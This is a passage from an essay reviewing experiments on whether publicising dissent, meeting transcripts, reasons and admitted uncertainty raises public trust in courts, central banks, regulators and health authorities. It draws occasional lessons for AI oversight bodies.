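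Reviewers disagree about whether unanimity also won over students who opposed the ruling. Bentsen says it did, while Salamone (2011), in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, reports that the effect appeared only among those who already agreed with the Court. The difference matters because an authority doesn't need much legitimacy to satisfy people who already like its decisions.

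Salamone's own experiment used 600 Americans from a nationally representative internet panel. He chose an issue people feel strongly about (same-sex unions), one of moderate importance to them (employers reading workers' text messages) and a minor one (whether people in contract disputes must try mediation or arbitration before going to court). The description of each ruling gave the vote as 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4, or left it out. He then asked participants whether they agreed with the ruling and, if not, whether they accepted it as final or wanted someone to challenge it.

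Reading about the vote never clearly changed how many people agreed with a ruling, but it did seem to affect how many opponents accepted it. The table shows the change in opponents' acceptance, in percentage points, compared with opponents who read nothing about the vote. Each cell gives the simple difference first, then Salamone's statistically adjusted estimate. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

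| Ruling | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | +2, then +1 | −3, then +4 | +3, then +1 |
| Employee privacy | +9, then +6 | +14, then +30* | +14, then +30* |
| Contract disputes | +17*, then +22* | +18*, then +26* | +9, then +16 |

Dissent helped on the privacy ruling, and one dissenter helped as much as four. Unanimity and an 8–1 vote both helped on contract disputes, so people seem to have responded to a large majority rather than to unanimity itself. On same-sex unions, neither dissent nor unanimity made a difference.

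The privacy result depends heavily on the adjustment, a technique called matching. Random assignment should produce similar groups on average, but small groups can differ by chance. Matching weights some people more than others so that the groups resemble each other in traits such as age, income and strength of opinion. This was reasonable here. In the group that read about an 8–1 privacy ruling, for instance, the share of opponents with strong opinions was 19 points higher than in the comparison group, which would have made that group harder to persuade.

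Still, only 57 opponents read about the 5–4 privacy ruling, so the raw difference of 14 points amounts to about eight people. An estimate that doubles after reweighting so few people deserves caution. Salamone also made 36 such comparisons across the three issues, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance. He found four after matching, which is more than chance would normally produce but not enough to make the exact pattern reliable.

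Salamone ran a similar experiment on lower courts, using rulings on affirmative action, the rights of criminal suspects and employers' liability, and found no evidence that unanimity or dissent had the same effect there. Perhaps people need to know something about a court before its internal votes mean anything to them.

### The Norwegian experiment

Bentsen's study was the first to test the question outside the United States. In November 2016 he showed three invented rulings to 1,085 members of a representative Norwegian survey panel. The rulings were about whether children could stay in Norway if the state deported their parents for living there illegally, whether employers could read messages on company phones, and whether neighbours had to try mediation before suing each other over things like trees and fences.

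Norway's Supreme Court usually sits in panels of five. Bentsen told a third of respondents that the judges had ruled unanimously, a third that they had split three to two, and a third nothing about the vote. He also varied which side won. He had already asked respondents for their own views, so he knew who had got the ruling they wanted. Everyone then rated how acceptable the decision was.

Dissent did not measurably reduce acceptance in any of the three cases. On the asylum ruling, acceptance was about 9 percentage points higher among people who read about a 3–2 split than among people who read nothing about the vote. Unanimity raised acceptance by about 5 points, which was too little to rule out chance. On the other two rulings, acceptance was about 4 points higher with dissent, but these differences were also not significant.

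Among Norwegians who read about the asylum ruling, acceptance was about 9 percentage points higher when they were told that the judges split 3–2 than when the vote was not mentioned. When the vote was not mentioned, acceptance was about 53 points lower among people who had wanted the opposite outcome than among those who had wanted the outcome the court chose. Liking the outcome therefore mattered nearly six times as much as knowing about the dissent. For the phone and neighbour rulings, the gap between supporters and opponents was wider, at 61 and 68 points, while the apparent effect of dissent shrank to about 4 points.

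A court deciding whether to publish its split votes should also consider what it would do otherwise. If it would say nothing about the vote, publishing comes out ahead by 90 people per thousand on the asylum ruling. If its judges would bargain to reach a unanimous opinion, the difference falls to about 40 per thousand, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 360 people in each group.

Bentsen credits procedural justice for the asylum result, but he didn't ask respondents whether they thought the procedure was fair. They read only a short phrase saying that a bare majority of three had outvoted two. Dissent also raised acceptance about as much among people who liked the ruling as among those who disliked it, which doesn't fit the idea that it consoles the losers. Bentsen suggests that when a question divides the country, people expect honest judges to be divided too. On this question,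 39 percent of respondents wanted the children to have a right to stay and 44 percent didn't. His explanation seems plausible only if people notice that the judges are split like the public, which the experiment didn't test. It's also possible that any detail about the vote makes an invented ruling more convincing, since on the neighbour dispute unanimity and dissent raised acceptance by almost the same amount.

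Norway is also an easy place to dissent. An independent board ranks the candidates for the Supreme Court, and when Bentsen wrote, the government had never changed the board's ranking. About one ruling in five includes a dissent. A Norwegian who reads about a 3–2 vote has little reason to suspect that the judges split along political lines, whereas an American can often guess from the vote count which judges were on each side. The experiments in *Beyond the myth of legality?* found that partisan motives reduce acceptance of a decision, so the same vote could reduce acceptance in the United States but not in Norway. The Florida experiment is weak evidence against this, for the reasons above.

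People can accept a ruling without having diffuse support, meaning loyalty to the court itself. Someone may accept a ruling about garden fences, for example, because he doesn't care about fences. Bentsen measured diffuse support before the respondents read anything and used it to predict their answers. Among people who disliked the asylum ruling, acceptance was almost 50 points higher for those with the highest regard for the court than for those with the lowest. That gap is about five times the effect of dissent, but it may have other causes, because Bentsen randomly assigned the vote people read about and could not assign their loyalty. He didn't measure loyalty again afterwards, so his experiment can't show whether years of published dissents would strengthen or weaken it.

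### How newspapers cover split rulings

Most people will never read a dissenting opinion. They hear about a split from journalists, who give divided rulings more space and harsher treatment.

Salamone analysed which Supreme Court rulings reached the front page of the *New York Times* between 1953 and 1995. Important cases tend to divide the justices, so he controlled for signs of importance such as the subject, whether the Court overturned precedent, and whether the newspaper had covered the oral argument. With these controls, a 5–4 ruling had about an 18 percent chance of reaching the front page, compared with 10 percent for a unanimous one. If the Court issued 40 unanimous and 20 5–4 rulings in a year, the front page would carry about four of each, making the Court look more divided to readers than it was.

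The extra attention is mostly critical. Salamone used editorials from about two dozen newspapers between 1994 and 2004 to estimate that a 5–4 ruling would attract 2.15 editorials and an otherwise similar 8–1 ruling 1.22. Nearly all of the difference came from editorials against the majority.

*Kelo v. City of New London*, a 2005 case about whether a city could take people's homes for private development, fits the pattern. The *New York Times* had treated it largely as local news and didn't cover the oral argument. After the Court ruled for the city by 5–4, the story made the front page, and 13 of the 15 newspapers that wrote editorials about it attacked the ruling. (It is only one example, and losing your house to a developer would probably have made people angry after a 9–0 vote as well.)

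Zilis (2017), in *The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus*, found a similar difference in tone. He took a random sample of prominent rulings from 1981 to 2007 and had two people score the coverage in three newspapers. He estimated that, in otherwise similar cases, 79 percent of the coverage would be favourable for a unanimous ruling and 58 percent for a 5–4 ruling. Quotations from the majority opinion made up about 8 percent of the text in unanimous cases and 3 percent in 5–4 cases. The average prominent ruling generated about 5,600 words of coverage, so those shares amount to roughly 450 and 170 words.

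Zilis then tested whether the tone of coverage matters. He recruited people online to read an article about a 1995 ruling on a university's refusal to fund a religious student magazine. Half read that supporters had "praised" the ruling and half that opponents had "criticized" it, in otherwise identical articles. Those who read about praise supported the ruling significantly more. The result was the same for other issues, including gun rights and term limits for Congress. Regard for the Court also increased support for the ruling, but only among people who read about praise. If this holds generally, the Court's legitimacy adds least to support for its rulings when the press is hostile, which is when that support would be most useful.

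These findings make the encouraging results from Norway and from Salamone's privacy case harder to apply to real life. Survey experiments mention a 3–2 vote in a few words, whereas actual dissents contain arguments, often angry ones, that journalists quote. When the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex in 2003, public support for gay rights fell. Researchers whom Salamone cites attribute this partly to the wide coverage of Justice Antonin Scalia's bitter dissent. The vote count may reassure people a little while the coverage does more harm. No experiment described here measured both effects in the same participants, so the overall effect is uncertain, and it probably depends on what the dissenters write. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, includes minority views in its own decisions rather than publishing them as separate attacks.

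The critical coverage isn't obviously bad for warranted trust. If four of nine judges think a ruling is wrong, readers should probably hear why. A court that gets kinder coverage by hiding a real split gains support it hasn't earned. Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice and future chief justice, made much the same point in 1928. He thought unanimity increased public confidence, but he didn't want judges to fake it.

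### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts did to its debates

Publishing disagreement can also increase or reduce it. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its members are the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington and the presidents of its regional banks, who take turns voting. In 1993 they learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their supposedly private meetings and that the public would be able to read them. From 1994 the committee released transcripts after a delay of several years, and it announced that it would also release those of earlier meetings, going back into the 1970s, as Woolley and Gardner describe in *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation*.

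This gave researchers a rare full record of what officials said when they thought no outsider would read it, and of what the same committee said once its members knew outsiders would.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage searched the transcripts for voiced dissent, meaning spoken disagreement with Chairman Alan Greenspan's proposed policy. Members became less willing to voice dissent after 1993. Voiced dissent is a better measure of candour than the formal vote because a member can argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

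Transparency may have effects besides silence, however. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for two opposite effects. One is discipline, where members who expect an audience prepare more carefully, and the other is conformity, where they avoid saying anything that might make them look foolish or out of step. Both would change what members say, so the researchers used computer programs to identify the topics in each member's remarks and track how they changed.

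The economy also changed after 1993, so simply comparing the years before and after would be misleading. Hansen and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences. They reasoned that publicity should affect newer members more than veterans, because newer members have less of a reputation to fall back on and so care more about what outsiders think of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newer members cite ten statistics per meeting before 1993 and sixteen afterwards, while veterans go from twelve to fourteen. Both groups faced the same economy, so the veterans' increase of two represents the general trend, and the newer members' additional increase of four is the estimated effect of publicity.

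They found evidence of both effects. Newer members prepared more for the discussion of the economy but took less part in the open debate about what to do. To judge which effect was more important, the researchers measured each member's influence by how much colleagues went on to talk about the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so by this measure the discipline effect was stronger.

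This finding mildly favours transparency, but it concerns what members discussed, not whether they set better interest rates. It is also compatible with the finding about voiced dissent, since a new member might bring better charts and persuade her colleagues to discuss them, but still decide not to tell the chairman that he is wrong. Losing that dissent could matter a lot. Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, in *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, also analysed the committee's transcripts and found that members learn from one another during a meeting, which they can't do if people keep their objections to themselves.

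### Votes that conceal disagreement

Formal dissent at the Fed changed too, but mainly among governors. Calomiris (2020) reports that regional bank presidents dissented 241 times and governors 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but that presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. Governors' dissents therefore fell from about 5.5 a year before 1994 to one every five years, while presidents' dissents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

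Presidents sat in the same meetings and faced the same publicity, yet they kept dissenting, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the transcripts were to blame. Calomiris argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Publication could have encouraged this, but so could a powerful chairman or a change in who became a governor. If an AI company's review panel began to publish transcripts, its members might likewise move their real arguments to private calls the day before a meeting.

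*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) compares formal dissents with the policies that Fed policymakers actually preferred, including their choices among the options in the staff's briefing book. It shows that they regularly disagreed about policy but rarely voted against the decision. They disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about how the economy works, not because they had different forecasts, and another month of data won't easily settle that kind of dispute.

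A body can publish every vote and still reveal little about its disagreements. A citizen who sees a long run of unanimous votes might conclude that the experts are sure of themselves, when several of them would have chosen a different interest rate.

### How households react to a split central bank

There is less evidence on how the public responds to dissent among central bankers than among judges. Grebe and Tillmann's *Dissent in the ECB's Governing Council Increases Households' Inflation Uncertainty* reports a randomised trial with the German central bank's household panel. They told participants about different voting outcomes in the council that sets interest rates for the euro area, and measured their inflation expectations before and after. They registered the trial as *Household Expectations and Dissent Among Policymakers*, planning for about 3,000 respondents in four groups of roughly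 750.

News of dissent made people less certain about future inflation. Someone who had expected 2 to 3 percent, for example, might now consider anything from 1 to 4 percent possible. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis allowed people with different characteristics to react differently, so the result is not very robust.

Uncertainty about inflation is also different from distrust of the central bank. If the people who set interest rates can't agree, future inflation may really be harder to predict, and a household that widens its forecast has understood the news correctly. But a central bank wants people to form similar expectations and plan around them, so it has a practical reason to dislike this uncertainty. The participants learned how the council had voted but not what the dissenters objected to. A short account of the dissenters' reasons might have left people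 less uncertain or given them more to worry about.

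## Open meetings or explained decisions: public bodies in Sweden and the Netherlands

The German households who became less certain about inflation had learned that the central bankers were split, but not why. Researchers in Sweden and the Netherlands have tested how people respond when public bodies give their reasons, and whether also opening the meetings helps. If an explanation is enough, a body can gain acceptance without making its members argue in public, a practice that seems to have reduced spoken dissent at the Federal Reserve.

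### A school meeting, open or closed

Four Swedish political scientists, Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, compared the two approaches in an experiment with upper secondary school students. The students read about a conference at which student and teacher representatives and the principal set rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, describe five versions of the story:

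- The representatives met behind closed doors and announced the decisions without reasons.
- They met behind closed doors and explained their reasons afterwards.
- They explained their reasons, and students could also watch the meeting through a web camera.
- The meeting was on camera, and participants read an extract in which the representatives argued from common interests, acknowledged each other's points and were prepared to change their minds.
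- The meeting was on camera, and participants read an extract in which the representatives made demands and threats and tried to get a deal.

The students then rated how fair the procedure had been. The closed meeting without reasons scored lower than every alternative. The reasoned debate scored higher than the closed meeting explained afterwards, and higher than the meeting with a camera but no footage shown to students. But the explained closed meeting scored about as well as the meeting with a camera but no footage shown, and about as well as the one where students saw the bargaining.

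In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) conclude that decision-makers can gain a good deal of legitimacy just by carefully explaining decisions they made in private. Full openness improves on this only if the debate is respectful and rational.

The bargaining did no measurable harm compared with an explanation alone, which is a little surprising, since one might expect threats to put people off. De Fine Licht and Naurin also don't report a significant difference between the bargaining and the reasoned debate, so the experiment is better evidence that a good debate helps than that a bad one hurts. The researchers wrote the debate themselves, whereas a real AI review panel that promised to publish its transcripts would have to make that promise before knowing whether its members would behave well.

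Explaining a decision may persuade people that it was right, or at least that the other side had a respectable case. It may also make people feel that officials are treating them with respect. In economists' theories of delegation, explanations are less reassuring because anyone can invent good reasons after the fact, so a suspicious person should want to watch the decision being made. The students' ratings don't fit these theories well, since the chance to watch had no measurable effect beyond that of the explanation.

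### Decisions about life and safety

De Fine Licht got a very different result when she asked ordinary citizens about health care. They read newspaper articles in which the health authorities stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation and spent the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. The articles varied in whether doctors or politicians had made the decision, whether they had first consulted a panel of citizens, and whether the coverage was favourable. A control group read only that the authorities had made the decision.

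The control group had the most trust in health care institutions. Its trust was significantly higher than even that of people who read a favourable article about a decision involving the citizens' panel.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the idea of a taboo trade-off, from the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock. Some choices require officials to weigh things that people don't think anyone should compare, such as money and a human life. Most people would agree that a health service can't pay for everything, but they may still resent reading about how somebody chose. (The control group also didn't know who had decided, so some of its members may simply have imagined someone better than the doctors or politicians in the articles.)

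De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, tested more directly whether the effect of transparency depends on the policy area. The public management website Business of Government (2014) describes the experiment, which had 1,032 participants. In one case, officials closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation. In the other, they built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. Participants read that the officials had given no explanation, had explained their reasons afterwards, or had made the decision in public.

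With full openness, people accepted the library closure even if they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, full openness made them more willing to protest, and an explanation afterwards worked better. According to Business of Government, de Fine Licht still thinks that some transparency is always better than none. That view is hard to reconcile with her health care experiment, although that experiment measured trust in institutions, while the traffic experiment measured fairness and willingness to accept the decision. In her dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, which covers five experiments, she acknowledges that transparency can have a negative effect in matters of life and death. She also concludes that justifications can work as well as more demanding forms of openness, or better.

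An AI panel is in much the same position as the traffic planners when it decides how much risk of a deadly cyberattack to tolerate for the sake of a useful product. A transcript of its members discussing how many deaths would be acceptable could provoke more anger than a written explanation of the same decision. But outsiders have the most reason to examine decisions like these.

### What people thought of a council after reading its minutes

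The school and health care experiments used short fictional accounts. Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, used the minutes of a Dutch local council. He compared people who saw the full minutes, people who saw only restricted information about them, and people who saw nothing.

Reading more made people think the council was less competent. People who saw only restricted information thought it was less honest than did people who had read nothing. This suggests that a body considering publishing redacted minutes faces an unpleasant choice, because the full record may make its members look muddled and the redacted one may make them look as if they have something to hide.

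Grimmelikhuijsen suggests that people expect councils to decide rationally and are disappointed by the chaos in the minutes. Outsiders often don't know what normal work looks like. De Fine Licht and Naurin mention a British proposal to put cameras in operating theatres. Surgeons feared that patients would lose faith in them after learning that they often operate to loud rock music. The music may look careless to a patient, but it may help a surgeon concentrate for eight hours. People who watch AI evaluators argue about whether a test result means anything could likewise mistake normal work for carelessness, though they could also be right if the test is poor.

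Information about process can also increase trust. In a 2018 article, Gregory Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen reported that people who learned about a local government's decision-making procedure trusted it more. A description of a procedure may reassure people even if a record of what was said while following it would not.

Officials also adapt to publicity. When the EU's Council of Ministers let television cameras into its meetings, ministers started having much longer private lunches beforehand. Sweden has had a constitutional principle of public access to official documents since the 18th century, and its officials have learned to settle sensitive matters by talking rather than writing things down. A commission that investigated Sweden's secret cooperation with NATO during the cold war had to go to London for some of the most important documents, because the Stockholm archives didn't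 have them.

De Fine Licht and Naurin call this window dressing. It may spare a body the loss of reputation that the Dutch council suffered, but the public learns little about how the body really decides. A leak or a journalist's investigation is harder to prepare for, so it is more credible and usually less flattering.

### Dutch regulators deal with an offender

The closest thing to a test of an AI inspectorate is an experiment about three Dutch regulators, which oversee financial markets, education and health care. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,546 adults who roughly matched the Dutch population in age, sex and education. Each respondent read about one regulator, so each regulator had a little over 500 respondents.

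All respondents first read a short description of what the regulator does. A control group, about a fifth of the sample, read nothing more. The rest read a two-part story about a lender, a school or a nursing home that had broken the rules.

In the first part, the regulator gave the offender a second chance and would check for improvement after a year. The article explained how the violation harmed clients, and said that an immediate sanction could cause financial problems that would also hurt clients and employees. Respondents then said whether they agreed with the decision.

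In the second part, the regulator imposed a sanction after all. The researchers randomly gave respondents one of four versions:

- the decision alone;
- the decision and how the regulator had reached it, including hearings;
- the decision and the main reason for it, which was to protect vulnerable customers, pupils or clients;
- the decision, the process and the reason.

Respondents then answered nine questions about the regulator's competence, honesty and concern for the public, and the researchers combined the answers into a single trust score. Finally, respondents said whether they agreed with the sanction.

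People who read the story trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The reported effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.020, means that what people read accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in their trust. Judging from the test statistics, everyone who read the story, taken together, scored roughly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) higher than the control group. The effect is modest, but respectable for two short articles.

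The effect differed between regulators. The last row of the table gives the share of the differences in trust that the information accounted for, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| | Financial markets | Education | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the regulator | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| Knew reasonably well what it does | 28% | 59% | 54% |
| Trusted it beforehand to do its job well | 63% | 70% | 69% |
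| Effect of information on trust | 1.3% (not significant) | 4.5% | 3.1% |

The version of the sanction people read made little difference to their trust in the regulator. Across the whole sample, people who read only the reason did not trust it significantly more than those who read one of the other versions (p = 0.55, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size). The reason alone produced significantly more trust only for the education regulator (p = 0.016).

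Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues think this is because people check an argument more carefully when they doubt the conclusion. Most respondents were happy to see a lender punished. They agreed less with fining a school, which takes money away from its pupils. They also rated the school decision as more difficult (3.64, against 3.42 for finance and 3.46 for health care). Simon and Scurich found a similar pattern in an experiment where people cared about a judge's reasoning only when they disliked the ruling.

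I'd be wary of this result, though.

One group in the comparison read about both the process and the reason. If reasons built trust, that group should also have shown more trust.

The experiment also can't show whether explaining a sanction or explaining leniency is better for trust, because everyone outside the control group read about the second chance first and the sanction afterwards. Respondents agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance, except in the education case, where they agreed with both about equally. The difference between the two decisions accounted for about 10 percent of the relevant variation in agreement, which is much larger than any effect the information had on trust.

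The main weakness of the experiment is that the control group never learned that the regulator had caught anyone. The other respondents read that it had spotted an offender, given the offender a fair chance and then punished it, which is roughly what people want from a regulator. Their trust may have risen because the regulator did its job well, and they might have reacted the same way if a newspaper had uncovered the case. Like the Dutch television series about judges, the experiment showed the public officials at their best. The three regulators paid for the data collection, and three of the six researchers worked for them.

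An AI inspectorate with the power to fine developers could publish very similar stories. It might report that a company skipped a safety test, was given a few months to put this right, and was fined when it didn't. But such a body would probably have most in common with the financial regulator, which does technical work, deals mainly with companies and is the least known of the three. The effect on trust for that regulator was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that reading about a regulator's decisions is less likely to make people feel closer to it when the subject is abstract. However, the difference between the regulators was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so finance may not be much of an exception.

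Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues also suggest that regulators gain more from openness than councils do because they are further from party politics. This may be right, but their respondents read short, tidy articles, while those in the council experiment read minutes. The two experiments therefore don't show how people would react to a regulator's minutes.

### Seeming open

People can only reward a public body for being open if they notice that it is. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht describes an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who thought a decision-making process was transparent also thought it was fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of transparency depended much more on cues, such as a statement by an outside source, than on how transparent the process actually was. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

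So an AI company might gain more trust when a respected outsider calls its review board open than when it publishes the board's minutes. That trust could be unwarranted, since the outsider could be wrong. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 75 studies, also found that information about public bodies' performance tends to have stronger effects when it comes from third parties.

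A related idea is that people value being able to look more than what they find. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, call this latent transparency and suggest it may explain the mixed results of earlier experiments. The Swedish school experiment gives the idea little support, because students who only knew about the camera rated the procedure no higher than students who got an explanation of a closed meeting.

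A public body's choice of what to disclose can also make people suspicious. Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency*, tested voluntary disclosures at a Turkish university during the COVID-19 pandemic. Good news made the university seem more trustworthy, but the information also seemed more biased, which reduced the gain. Bad news directly lowered trust but seemed less biased, which helped.

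The researchers also varied the comparison that came with the news. Comparisons with others strengthened the effects of good and bad news, and reduced scepticism more than comparisons with the past did. An AI institute might therefore report how its tests perform against those of other institutes, as well as any improvement since last year.

Public bodies can also publish the research behind a decision. *Communicating the Evidence* (2026) examines how people respond to this when governments use evidence to justify a new policy, and notes that earlier work suggests a positive effect. Publishing the research would be a more demanding form of transparency in rationale because an expert could check whether the evidence supports the stated reasons, though most of the public would still have to rely on the expert.

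### How large is the average effect?

Wang and Guan (2023), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, pooled 436 estimates from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government. The average effect was positive (0.13), but it was weaker for transparency about decision-making and for transparency that reaches people through computers. Minutes on an AI institute's website would fall into both categories.

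An effect of 0.13 is small on either of the scales that meta-analyses commonly use. Suppose 100 people who received no information from a public body are ranked from least to most trusting. If information had no effect, the average person who received it would rank about 50th. If 0.13 is a difference in standard deviations, that person would rank about 55th. If it is a correlation, and half of the people in the study received information, that person would rank about 60th. The Dutch regulators' articles moved the average reader to about 64th.

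Averages like this also hide a lot of disagreement among studies. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 187 studies of government transparency from 1990 to 2015. Fifteen tested its effect on trust empirically: seven found a positive effect, three a negative effect, four mixed effects and one no effect. Only four had empirical results on legitimacy, two of them positive and two mixed. All seven studies of corruption linked greater transparency to less corruption. Transparency may therefore be worth having as a check on officials, even if it does little to increase public trust in them.

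Results on trust and legitimacy depend on the method. In most surveys, transparency is associated with greater trust, while experiments and case studies tend to show mixed or negative effects. Ripamonti, in a thesis on government disclosure, attributes the difference to common source bias, which arises when researchers take their measures of transparency and trust from the same source.

Suppose a survey asks a man how open his local council is and how much he trusts it. The council has just repaired his street, so he gives it four out of five on both questions. His neighbour, angry about a parking fine, gives it two on both. Neither has read anything the council has published, but their answers make it look as if openness produces trust. Experiments avoid this problem. To the extent that the average of 0.13 includes such surveys, it probably overstates what a body would gain by publishing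 more.

### Overload, prior trust and powerlessness

Wang and Guan also found that the effect doesn't rise linearly with the amount of transparency. Information overload is one possible reason. If an AI institute publishes 300 pages of test results, a reader may stop reading early and rely on a general impression of the institute or the government. Readers who already know how a body works may cope better. In the council experiment, people who were well informed about the process relied on that knowledge when judging the council's competence, and less on how credible they found the message on the website.

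Prior trust affects how people interpret what they read. De Fine Licht and Naurin argue that showing the public more of a decision-maker it already dislikes won't help, because people tend to find confirmation of what they already believe. The pictures of gavels and robes likewise brought out some Americans' existing attitudes towards the Supreme Court. A widely distrusted AI company may therefore get little credit for explanations that would work well for a respected public regulator.

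Sometimes the distrust is justified. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite a comparison of countries by Monika Bauhr, Marcia Grimes and Niklas Harring, which found that in countries with relatively high corruption, greater transparency went with lower trust in institutions. If people there were learning how corrupt their officials were, they had good reason to trust them less.

Openness can also remind people that they have no say. Someone who finds a panel's reasons for releasing a model unconvincing can't vote the panel out, and may feel more powerless than before reading them. Asking for the public's views may not solve this. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which people who had a voice but little influence reacted worse than people who had no voice. A company that invited comments on a planned release and then ignored them might lose more support than if it had never asked.

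## Admitting risks, uncertainty and mistakes: vaccines and science

The Turkish university that volunteered bad news about itself lost some trust but seemed less biased. Health authorities and scientists face the same trade-off, and researchers have run many experiments on what happens when they admit to something. But people often confuse quite different admissions. An AI institute that has tested a model could admit any of the following:

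- the model has a downside, such as giving some help to people who plan cyberattacks;
- the evidence is uncertain, because the tests may have missed other dangers;
- the institute made a mistake, for instance by testing the wrong version of the model.

Reporting a risk is part of an institute's job, and even an excellent institute will be uncertain about a lot, so only a mistake counts against it. Even if people react well to a frank statement about side effects, they may still react badly to an admission that the institute was wrong.

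### Vaccine side effects

When COVID-19 vaccines arrived, some researchers called for "radical transparency", meaning health authorities should disclose everything about the vaccines, including facts that might put people off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this on more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Participants read either vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine or messages that openly described its features, which were negative in some versions and neutral or positive in others.

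Being open about negative information on the vaccine made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

Willingness to take a vaccine and trust in the authority can move in opposite directions because people learn about both the vaccine and the authority from the same message. Suppose a woman reads in an authority's announcement that a vaccine causes a serious side effect in one person in 100,000. She is now a little less keen to take it. But she has also learned that the authority will tell her things it might have preferred to hide, which gives her a reason to believe its next announcement.

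In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen calls this kind of hesitancy "reason-based". A doctor can still explain to the woman why the vaccine is worth the risk, whereas someone who suspects a cover-up may not listen. Petersen also expects the trust to help when people need another dose or another health crisis begins. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a much longer study.

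A health authority faces a dilemma over admitting a vaccine's risks, because it wants people both to trust it and to take the vaccine. An AI institute doesn't need anyone to use the models it tests, so it loses little if its warnings put people off. A company's review board is in a more awkward position, because a warning that earns the board some trust could also drive away the company's customers.

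However, bad news doesn't always increase trust. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports an experiment on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) revised vaccine statement, which CIDRAP describes as anti-science. People who read the revised statement judged vaccines riskier, and apparently trusted the CDC less, than people who hadn't read it. So the gain in the American and Danish experiments probably came from the impression of honesty rather than the negative content.

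Some vaccine-hesitant people say themselves that poor communication put them off. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 such people reported that scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. About 61 percent of the 265 thought that key information was missing, for example about harms and uncertainties, but about 91 percent complained that the communication was incomprehensible. (People who already disliked vaccines may have been glad to blame the communication, so these answers are weaker evidence than the experiments.)

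### Uncertain evidence

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop trusting them. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experimental studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 studies had null results.

The 23 null results rule out the idea that admitting uncertainty usually does serious damage to trust. If it lowered trust by half a standard deviation, an experiment comparing two groups of 200 people would almost certainly detect the difference, so that many null results would be extremely unlikely. But if it lowered trust by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the same experiment would miss the difference about five times in six. Pooling the studies makes small effects easier to find, though it can't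 exclude very small ones. The meta-analysis counts equally against the hope that admitting uncertainty will raise trust.

Many of the studies also had a flaw that would hide an effect. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), the supposedly certain message contained hedges such as "about" or "maybe" in 18 of the 28. If both groups read hedged statements, their trust will naturally be similar. Dries and colleagues therefore looked separately at the seven studies without major flaws and again found no effect, although seven is a small number of studies.

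The conditions in the studies also differ from those in which a real oversight body works. According to Reporterzy.info, 27 used fictitious texts and only six presented a government institution as the source. Almost all measured trust immediately after people read a single message.

An average of zero could also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that people's reactions to uncertainty depend on whether the evidence fits what they already believe. If an institute announces that a model is probably dangerous but that its tests leave room for doubt, people who already fear AI may resent the hedge, while people who think the fears are overblown may appreciate it. The average effect would be zero if half the public lost 0.2 standard deviations of trust and the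 other half gained 0.2.

This would be fairly good for legitimacy, since the people who disliked a finding would respond best to the institute's admission that it may be wrong. But people already inclined to support the institute would become less enthusiastic.

The kind of uncertainty may matter too. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators seem very slightly more credible (0.09 standard deviations). News that experts disagreed (−0.12) and technical uncertainty such as error ranges (−0.15) both made attitudes slightly more negative, but neither affected credibility.

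An earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, also found no benefits from revealing expert disagreement. Unlike Guo and colleagues, it found only positive or null effects from error ranges in the studies it covered.

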